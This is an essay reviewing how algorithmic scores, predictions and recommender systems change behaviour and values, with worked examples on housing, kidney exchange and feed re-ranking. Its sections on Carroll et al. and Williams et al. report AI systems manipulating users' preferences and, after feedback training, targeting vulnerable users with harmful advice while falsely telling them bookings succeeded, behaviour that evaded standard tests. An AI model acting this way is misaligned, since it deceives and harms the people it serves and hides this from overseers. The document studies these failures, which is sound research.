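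YouTube's recommendations rewarded children's videos that combined popular keywords and characters, and producers made them in enormous numbers, some of them disturbing. After an essay about the videos spread widely in 2017, YouTube removed channels for breaking its guidelines. Johnny Tanner, one of the producers, said he could not find out what he had done wrong, and that he had learned to "do whatever it took to please the algorithm". Another complained that YouTube's algorithm had promoted such material for a year before the company blamed the people who made it. Slee argues that companies can profit by letting an algorithm encourage behaviour that their published values forbid, and enforcing those values only when their reputation is at risk.

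Policing can extend to people who never agreed to use a system. During a trial of facial recognition in London, police fined a man who had covered his face and objected when they questioned him. Policing can also stop people from correcting a system's mistakes. Caseworkers in Ontario sometimes entered false data into welfare software because they had no other way to get the result their professional judgement supported. A rule against false data would stop these workarounds as well as fraud.

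These cases show that owners of scores sometimes take on policing, but not how often they have to. The argument is also weaker where the best way to raise a score is to do what the institution wants. For example, a tenant who pays her rent on time to improve her record is responding to an incentive, but her landlord has no reason to stop her.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool predicts which children are at risk of abuse or neglect. Contact with social services can raise a family's score, so some families feel they must avoid services that would help them. Slee quotes Virginia Eubanks's warning that the tool might "create the very abuse it seeks to prevent". If that happened, gaming the score by avoiding services would have altered the outcome as well as the data.

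### When a prediction changes the outcome

A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it changes what it predicts. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data, but here the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution that results from acting on that model's predictions. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

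PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. A stable model may not be optimal, and refusals by landlords can show why.

Suppose a screening company estimates how likely people with old convictions are to leave rent unpaid, and landlords refuse any group whose risk is 10 per cent or more. The company collects records from whoever eventually houses these people, even if other landlords refused them first. If landlords accept these applicants straight away, 8 per cent leave rent unpaid. If landlords refuse them, they spend months in temporary housing, some lose their jobs, and 12 per cent leave rent unpaid once they find a tenancy.

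If the company starts with an estimate of 12 per cent, landlords refuse the applicants, and the next year's data show a risk of 12 per cent, so retraining leaves the estimate unchanged. If it starts with 8 per cent, landlords accept them, and the data then show a risk of 8 per cent. Each estimate is accurate once landlords have acted on it, so both would pass an audit that compared predictions with outcomes. The lower estimate is better for the applicants and also has a smaller average squared error, 0.074 compared with 0.106, because the outcome varies less. The company could discover this by arranging for landlords to house a random sample of applicants at once, but not by retraining on its existing records.

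Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable, close-to-optimal model if the measure of error meets certain conditions and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. The landlords' cut-off violates the second requirement, because moving the estimate from 9.9 to 10.1 per cent raises the true risk by four percentage points. Lending decisions often have cut-offs too, so lenders cannot assume that the guarantee applies to them.

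In another example, a coin's chance of landing heads depends on a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and on the prediction itself. The chance is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Here μ is the effect of the feature alone and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model, which again means only the one with the smallest prediction error, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the results for coins with X = +1 when μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

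| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads, predicting 70 per cent when the truth is 65. It still has the smallest error because its predictions push the chance of heads further from one half, which makes the result easier to guess. For coins with X = −1, it pushes the chance of heads down in the same way. If heads meant default and X marked two groups of borrowers, the model with the smallest error would widen the gap between the groups' default rates. A designer who takes performativity into account still has to decide which outcomes are good for people, since minimising error may favour making them predictable.

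*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea that forecasts change what they forecast to work on economic forecasting from 1928 onwards. It connects this idea with the retraining of language models, whose output can enter the text from which later models learn. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, reports a proof that such retraining also settles at a stable point if generated text is a small enough part of the new data. Here too, a stable result is not necessarily one that people would choose.

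### When people come to want what is measured

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of them, and the simplified version takes over her reasoning. Value capture changes what a person wants, whereas she can game a score or suffer from a prediction about her without her values changing. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about her step count. A student who came to university to learn pursues grades, a researcher who wanted to understand something pursues citations, and a person who joined Twitter to talk to people pursues likes and retweets.

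Nguyen thinks value capture happens because numbers, unlike subtle values, are clear, easy to compare and easy to defend to other people. He objects that people then stop working out for themselves what a value such as health should mean in their own lives. A step counter's definition of health suits its manufacturer and makes it possible to compare millions of users, but a swimmer with a bad knee may need a different one. She might notice this by paying attention to how she feels, unless she has already accepted the counter's definition.

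In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) raises a related concern from anthropology. She argues that values arise from what people do together, so optimising a measure of a value can destroy the practices that gave the value meaning. She compares this with James Scott's account of scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany, where foresters planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared away the undergrowth. Timber production rose, but the soil degraded and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. People noticed this damage only after several generations. The comparison illustrates how slowly the damage might appear, but forests don't have values, so it is not evidence that people's values change.

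Shared measures also do things that private judgement cannot. A student whose family knows no lawyers can use a ranking to compare law schools, while one with well-connected parents can ask them for advice. Without counts, patients could not press a hospital to explain its death rate, and campaigners could not show that a landlord refuses everyone with a conviction. If every hospital defined success in its own way, nobody outside could show that one was failing. Large groups also need a common goal to work together, and a crude one that everybody understands may achieve more than a subtle one that each person interprets differently.

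This is a good reason to keep public measures, but it does not require anyone to adopt them as personal values. A doctor can report her hospital's death rate and still care about patients who will die whatever she does. However, people may find it hard to pursue a number at work every day and remember that it stands for something else. How often the benefits of measurement come with value capture depends on whether people can do this, which is a psychological question.

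### Whether scores change values or only behaviour

Slee recounts Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of how the U.S. News & World Report rankings affected American law schools. Employers used the rankings to identify good students, so students relied on them when choosing where to apply, and schools that wanted those students had to compete for a higher rank. The rankings came to dominate many aspects of law school life.

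That is strong evidence that scoring changes behaviour, but it could occur without any change in values. A dean who thinks the ranking is foolish may still chase it because her school will lose students if she doesn't. Another dean may have come to believe that a higher-ranked school is better. While the ranking lasts, the two may act identically, so their behaviour does not reveal whose values have changed. Removing the ranking would help to tell them apart. The first dean would return to her earlier priorities, while the second would probably keep chasing what the ranking had rewarded. This test is imperfect, because habits and contracts can persist after the reasons for them are gone.

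Some evidence suggests that values can survive scoring and measurement. After receiving risk scores for defendants, judges in Virginia continued to treat young defendants leniently. Twitter users said they did not want more of the political posts that its engagement-based feed had chosen. If using Twitter had made people want whatever the algorithm selected, their answers should have matched its choices more closely. However, both groups had some independence. The judges could ignore the scores, and the users were answering a researcher's question away from the pressure of scrolling.

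The Twitter experiment found that people felt slightly worse about their political opponents, but it measured this right after they read the posts, so the effect may have been a passing irritation rather than a change in values. Values do change over longer periods, as American attitudes to paying for a military substitute did, but many other things changed in those decades too. This evidence supports a firm conclusion about behaviour but only a tentative one about values. Value capture is a plausible account of what can happen to people, and many will recognise it in themselves, but to show that scoring causes lasting changes, researchers would have to follow people after the scoring stopped.

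### By which preferences to judge a system that changes them

If a system can change what someone wants, their satisfaction with the result no longer shows that the system served them well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She then approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

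To study cases where a person's values change, researchers adapted a standard model of sequential decisions in which one reward function scores every step. In their version, the function can change from step to step, partly because of what the system does. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best according to every reward function the person might come to have, because somebody then has to decide which function counts.

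In a second example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one at 100. Over three steps the total is 100, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

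Judging the system by Bob's original preferences would prevent his conversion to conspiracy theories. But if he already believed in them when the system learned his preferences, the same rule would keep him a believer and draw him back whenever he began to doubt. The rule can also make someone miserable. Derek, another hypothetical person, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

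They compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement the system serves | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what she wanted before the system influenced her |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or leave her unhappy later |
| The preferences she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and may still influence her |
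| The person's at each moment, with no influence on how her preferences develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| The person's at the present step only | Can still reward immediate influence, such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may lead her away from it |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction |

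Preserving people's values sometimes has to include leaving them free to change those values, so a system that serves only a person's original preferences is flawed. Suppose a landlord who has refused applicants with convictions for ten years begins to think she was wrong. Software that preserved her earlier values would go on rejecting such applicants.

The mathematics alone cannot distinguish welcome influence from manipulation. The numbers in Bob's example would equally fit a man who hates running until a coach persuades him to try it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent what people think about being changed. Someone might be glad that an argument changed her mind but furious to learn that flattery had changed it, even if she ended up with the same preferences. Asking how the change came about therefore seems more promising than looking for the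 one correct version of a person, although it requires a view about which methods of influence are legitimate.

Their examples are deliberately tiny and contain no data from people. This shows that an objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume the system knows exactly how preferences change, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first settling on a theory.

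### Training language models on simulated users

In the case of Alice, the assistant finds a harmful way to increase satisfaction because training rewards it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn such strategies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. Other language models played the users and rated its answers with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until satisfaction stopped rising.

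The conversations had 128,000 different openings and were of four kinds: users discussed a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, asked for advice about trying something harmful, asked for help with a booking, or asked for an opinion on politics. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. When the booking software failed, the model told users that their booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

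Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations "gameable", meaning that they would give good ratings to harmful encouragement. The background text portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. According to the researchers, the result did not depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

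Harm to such a small group is easy to miss. An inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a gameable user. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent of gameable users scored no worse than the original. The model misled users selectively, based on what it could infer about each one, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants systems to treat people as individuals.

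The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the total. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though not reliably. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

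Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of real ones, partly for ethical reasons. Their instructions largely determined what the simulated users would reward, so the study cannot show how many real people would reward the same things. They cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators and found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince people that wrong answers are right. Users' ratings may also have contributed to the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update.

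The experiment shows more about exploiting people's weaknesses than about changing their values. In the therapy conversations, the model answered each user once, and users were already willing to reward encouragement. In the conversations about trying something harmful, the model's advice changed what users chose to do, but these conversations lasted only two steps. The experiment also included training over as many as ten steps, which would leave more room to alter what a user wanted, but this training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than the short conversations had. It therefore remains unknown what a better training method would teach a model to do over months of talking to the same person.

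## Designs that try to keep values in the system

A designer who knows that a system is missing a value can measure the value and add it to the objective, ask the people affected what they value and why, or decide not to optimise at all. Researchers have tried the first approach on social media, where they can change what people see and then ask them how they feel.

### Re-ranking feeds to reduce hostility

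*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that reordered posts on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the political posts in their feeds to a language model. The model checked each post for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising.

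In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported results for the 1,256 people who completed the ten-day study. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, one experiment moved polarising posts far down the feed and another added more of them, each with its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after.

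People who saw fewer polarising posts finished 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The preprint compares each shift to at least three years of the recent rise in American polarisation. Both intervals come close to zero, but opposite changes in two separate experiments are more convincing than either change alone. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling the calmer feed, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Time on the site, reposts and likes did not change significantly. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had removed no posts because doing so might raise censorship concerns.

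A week is too short to show whether such effects last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of each party or that supporters of both parties would probably value.

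Across all five new rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes more per day on X, so such a change would not necessarily reduce a platform's engagement. The trial found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although the researchers found no sign that the new rankings had affected who dropped out.

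Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation about as much as any other, by 0.044 standard deviations, but lowered the user experience score by 0.068. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the team had not tested its rankings on users enough, or that news about the other party is depressing. A platform that wanted both less polarisation and happier users would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

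### Whether the new measure becomes another proxy

The trial measured polarisation as the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other. The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, as well as warmer towards the other. Few people would ask a platform to make them like their own side less, so the gap is a proxy for a better goal, such as citizens who can disagree without hatred.

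The experiments had some protection against Goodhart's law because the software ranked posts by their text, while the researchers measured success with a survey. The software therefore could not raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the survey. A platform that trained its ranking on the survey answers would lose that independent check. Writers might also adapt if a platform ranked everyone's feed this way. Stray and colleagues expect journalists and politicians to produce more constructive material, but both groups might equally learn which phrases the classifier rewards. An extension that alters only a few thousand feeds gives them little reason to do either.

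Promoting a message that supports a value can backfire if the system's objective stays the same. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. In a randomised experiment, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent among people who had the boost. Their overall use rose by 2.18 per cent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. According to Luo and colleagues, the platform's algorithm had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. The campaign revealed this demand, and the algorithm, which was still optimised for engagement, then served them more celebrity videos.

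Letting users set the objective avoids some of the problems of optimising for measured behaviour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label posts with 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring and achievement. Users chose how much weight each value should get. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell a feed ranked by their chosen values from the ordinary one, but this became harder when they combined several values. The two rankings were almost unrelated, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Recognising a feed is a modest test, however, because someone could identify the "caring" feed and still dislike it after a month.

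The housing charity could add second chances to its objective in a similar way, by awarding points for each person with an old conviction whom it houses, up to a target of 25. Suppose 40 applicants have old convictions. Thirty have a single shoplifting conviction from twenty years ago and a 6 per cent risk of leaving rent unpaid, the same as everyone else. The other ten have more serious records and a 12 per cent risk. If the objective also rewards collecting rent, the software will choose all 25 from the thirty, and the charity will meet its target without housing any of the ten people whose records still count against them.

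### Asking people what they value and why

The charity could catch this mistake by asking its trustees what the target was for. Asking users what they want also helps with social media feeds, although the gains vary. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56 per cent of the posts in a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, compared with 50 per cent in the baseline feed. A feed built from a structured form they filled in did no better than the baseline.

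One interview may not be enough, because people forget what they asked for. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built an extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people small questions as they scroll, such as whether they want more videos like the current one. It then simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's recommendations towards their answers. Over ten days, 49 per cent of the videos shown to its users were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20 per cent for people who had to remember to update their preferences. Only 15 people took part, so a larger trial could produce quite different percentages.

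These systems record what people want but not why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reasons are essential. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to family pressure, and a list of her preferences would be the same in either case. The paper also describes how a value gets lost as it passes between institutions. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the algorithm, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. "Full-stack" alignment means correcting the institutions as well as the software.

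Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would give values a structure that a preference ranking lacks. Such a model should separate values from cravings and fads, represent commitments that people share, and include enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in a new situation. It would limit what can count as a value without choosing which values anyone should hold, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence. For example, an assistant asked for help with health might learn that the user cares about vitality and joy, and stop trying to maximise her lifespan. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, but a thick model makes them explicit so that people can debate them. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

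*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. In their study, a chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult case and helps her list these things on a card. Other participants then say whether someone who moved from one card's value to another's would have become wiser. Their answers form a "moral graph", whose arrows point from each value to the one that people consider wiser for that kind of case.

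Suppose the charity uses this method to decide how to treat a woman convicted of burglary fifteen years ago. Dora, a trustee, tells the chatbot to refuse her because tenants deserve to feel safe. The chatbot asks about a time when Dora judged well whether someone was safe. She recalls that she stopped worrying about a man the charity housed after prison when he began collecting an elderly neighbour's prescriptions. After some corrections, her card reads, "Look for people who rely on the applicant, and for promises she kept when nobody was checking." Another trustee, Evan, ends up with a card that reads, "Apply the same published rule to everyone, so that nobody depends on a caseworker's sympathy."

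The charity then tells 50 other people about someone who used to decide by Evan's card and now decides by Dora's, and asks whether that person has become wiser. If 38 say yes, the charity adds an arrow to the graph from Evan's card to Dora's. For a flat in a refuge for victims of violence, the same people's answers might reverse the arrow. The interview has turned a demand for safety into an account of what makes a person safe to live beside. Choices between pairs of applicants would not have produced that account, however many the charity collected.

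Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, using three divisive questions, including one about abortion. About 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. These figures are high for such subjects, but they measure satisfaction with the process, and a model trained on the graph might still behave badly. The chatbot also has a large influence because it helps word the cards, and people may accept a flattering description of how they decide. Dora's card requires information that the charity's records do not contain. If the charity's software started counting letters from people who rely on an applicant, applicants would soon start collecting them.

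*Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems*, an essay that also calls for richer moral concepts in AI, concedes that measuring them invites Goodhart's law. It replies that simpler measures are even easier to game, and that a system with many values and no fixed ranking has no single thing to maximise. The first reply is reasonable, but the second works only until someone has to make a decision, because any rule for combining the values gives software something to maximise.

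### A public ranking of kidney patients

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) traced public input through to an algorithm's decisions. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. A computer searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and often finds several that help equally many.

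The researchers first asked people which characteristics should and should not affect a patient's priority. They used the answers to choose three: age, drinking habits before diagnosis and general health. Other participants chose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in these respects, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn those choices into scores. The algorithm still helped as many patients as possible. It used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that helped the same number, choosing the set whose patients had the highest total score.

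This design gives strict priority to the number of transplants. That works better here than it did for the road planner because transplants come in whole numbers, so ties are common and the second consideration can break them. In simulations, how people ranked the types of patient made a difference to who received a kidney, but their exact scores mattered little. This is reassuring because people's answers are more likely to get the order right than the precise weights.

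The method faithfully carried the participants' values into the system, but those values left little room for second chances. Participants gave lower priority to patients who had drunk heavily, so the algorithm ranked these patients lower because of their past behaviour. The patients had no special say in the ranking. Asking participants to explain their choices, as priority-aware learning does, might have shown whether they blamed heavy drinkers or only expected the transplants to fail, and a hospital could then have treated the two reasons differently.

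### Who decides when people disagree

Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than search for the one true moral theory. He discusses several ways to find such principles. One is to look for what people already agree on, such as basic human rights, even if their reasons differ. Others are to ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their position in society, or to have people vote.

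Relying on agreement might stop the charity from refusing people over arrests that never led to a conviction, but leave open how to treat burglary. A trustee who did not know whether she would be an applicant, a neighbour or a donor would probably want convictions to stop counting eventually, but she still would not know whether to choose five years or fifteen. A vote gives a definite answer, though 60 existing tenants would easily outvote four applicants with convictions.

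Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, think such disputes show that engineers mistake normative indeterminacy for normative uncertainty. Normative uncertainty means that a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, whereas indeterminacy means that people have not agreed on a standard for it to learn. If the charity's trustees have never discussed burglary, a system given more of their past decisions will average their habits and present the result as a policy.

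Chang's cases of parity involve one person or committee choosing between very different goods. Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes a hard choice a political one. They want people affected by a system to be able to influence its design from the start and to report problems once it is running. They think deliberation should be the goal of AI safety as well as a means to it. But deliberation takes time, and confident speakers can dominate it. It may also end in deadlock, and the charity would still need a rule for that case. Leaving the old policy in place, for example, would favour whoever liked it.

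Sacred values make voting harder to defend. If 900 residents want a road through a burial ground that 100 others hold sacred, the majority can win every vote without giving up anything it holds sacred itself. A veto for the 100 would protect the ground, but other groups could then claim vetoes too, until no route remained. A council could instead decide in advance which kinds of claim justify a veto, such as those over graves that a community still tends. People would still argue over which claims qualify, but they would do so before anyone knew which road was at issue.

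The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which a ranking meant to bridge divides sometimes increased agreement between liberals and conservatives, while one based on "intelligence" made people's factual judgements more accurate. A platform that can't fully achieve both has to decide which matters more, even though both sound attractive.

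### The case for not predicting

Some critics want institutions to stop ranking people by predicted behaviour. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, examines systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. It reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight important applications in detail, including COMPAS. It makes seven criticisms and finds that all of them apply to all eight applications. It argues that redesigning the systems would not easily fix these problems, so developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

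Several of the criticisms, such as poor proxies and gaming, would also apply to less ambitious uses of data. Others are objections to prediction itself. A correct prediction may lead to a bad decision because it does not indicate what would help. A court that knows a defendant will probably miss his hearing could jail him, but it could also send a reminder or pay his bus fare. Another criticism is that letting people contest decisions uses up the time savings that justified automation. If software saves the charity ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications a year, it frees about 167 hours, but 200 one-hour appeals would take 200 hours.

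People may do worse than the algorithm. Judges also predict behaviour, and most of the bail judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court that removes the algorithm but still jails people according to their risk keeps the same objective and probably makes more mistakes.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, argues that an algorithm should have to meet the standards of a good procedure, and that beating an unaided person is not enough. Organisations seldom leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person's intuition, because individuals are biased and their reasoning is hard to inspect. They use procedures that require reasons and allow challenges. The chapter also gives an example of software missing an absurdity that a human reviewer would have seen at once. On a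 form for allocating home care, the assessor recorded that a patient had no foot problems because the patient was an amputee.

This answers the reply only where a good procedure exists or could exist. The chapter notes that bureaucracies can be as capricious as individuals and more dehumanising. The form in its example applied rules that people had written, without machine learning, so abandoning prediction would not have helped the amputee.

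The case against prediction is strongest where an institution can do without any forecast, human or automated. Suppose the charity has ten flats and 40 suitable applicants. Ten applicants have old convictions and a 12 per cent risk of leaving rent unpaid, while the other 30 have a 6 per cent risk. Ranking by risk gives every flat to someone in the lower-risk group and leads to an average of 0.6 unpaid tenancies. A lottery raises the average to 0.75, but gives each person with a conviction a one in four chance of a home instead of none. One extra unpaid tenancy for every 67 flats seems a small loss in return. If the riskier group had a 60 per cent risk, the lottery would lead to an average of 1.95 unpaid tenancies, which many charities could not afford.

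Refusing to predict therefore does the least harm when predictions are weak, which is also when they give the least reason to exclude anyone. The harm is greatest when predictions are accurate and a mistake could be disastrous. A court cannot draw lots to decide whether to release a man who has threatened to kill his wife, and the judge has to predict what he will do whether or not she uses software. Quantilisers and early stopping are less drastic restraints, but they still rely on the proxy, so someone has to judge how far to trust it.

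### Which parts of a value each design can hold

The designs protect different parts of a second chance and of a sacred value.

| Design | Second chances | Sacred values |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the value and add it | A minimum number of homes or loans for people with old records | A limit on damage, if it enters as a constraint |
| Ask people what they value and why | Which signs of change should count, and when a record should stop mattering | What the refusal covers, such as money but not a child's safety |
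| Do not predict or rank | An equal chance whatever the record | Protection from being given a price |

Weights and targets suit a value like giving second chances better than they suit a sacred value. The charity can calculate what it would give up by forgiving old records and accept that loss, so a weight or a target makes sense even if the software meets it with the smallest loss possible. No weight on the burial ground would satisfy the community, because any weight would allow the site to be traded for something else. The weights in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' feeds would likewise allow trade-offs against any value that a user held sacred.

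Asking people gets closest to the content of both values, because they can say whether a refusal covers tiny risks or whether ten lawful years should outweigh a burglary. But asking does not give their answers any authority. The kidney study shows that a public may choose to be unforgiving, and a community that explains why its graves matter may still be outvoted.

A lottery gives the applicant with a conviction the same chance as anyone else, but nobody considers what she has done since or decides to forgive her. If she loses, her fifteen good years will have made no difference. Likewise, leaving the burial ground out of the software's calculations avoids assigning it a value but does not stop anyone from building a road over it.

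The charity could combine the designs by using each for a different purpose. It could ask trustees, tenants and people with convictions when a record should stop counting, set an expiry rule based on their answer, and draw lots among all applicants who meet the remaining conditions. It could then count unpaid rent, complaints and the number of people with convictions it has housed, and use those figures to review the policy but not to rank applicants. The figures would be less likely to become unreliable in the way Goodhart described, because no software would be optimising them, though managers whose jobs depended on the figures might still try to improve them.

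### When remaining misalignment is acceptable

Any such arrangement will sometimes act against somebody's values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unavoidable, and that designers should ask which failures a society can accept instead of only trying to align a system as closely as possible. The paper is about robots that keep learning after people start using them, but its reasons apply more widely. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone, the chosen values may conflict, values change, and software may not capture their full complexity. The paper claims that perfect alignment is impossible, but these reasons show only that it is very unlikely.

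Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the designer does. A good designer makes sure they cannot fall far or land on concrete. Similarly, they accept the risk left after all reasonable precautions only if it meets three conditions. It must be limited in severity, duration and the number of people exposed, as well as in probability. Someone must be able to justify it publicly, including who bears it and who had the power to accept it. And people must be able to revise the judgement when circumstances change, as when hotter summers make a metal slide dangerous. They would therefore introduce robots in stages, starting where people can still intervene and stopping if the risk grows.

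Many mistakes about second chances could pass this test. If the charity's rule wrongly excludes someone, the charity can reassess her next month and change the rule if the mistake keeps happening. The damage is harder to limit when every landlord in a city uses the same rule, because she may lose her job while she waits. Destroying a grave is irreversible, and van Lier and colleagues say that a low probability does not make irreversible harm acceptable. Applied strictly, this principle is the hard zero-risk constraint that left the planner with no routes.

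The planner therefore still needs a numerical cap, which the framework does not supply. American government guidance on AI risk, which the paper cites, leaves organisations, communities and regulators to set their own tolerance. An institution that profits from a risk has a reason to set the tolerance high and call the result acceptable. The paper's demand for justification is a partial safeguard because it distinguishes what people put up with from what is ethically acceptable. A community may put up with a road near its graves because nobody told it about the risk or offered another route.
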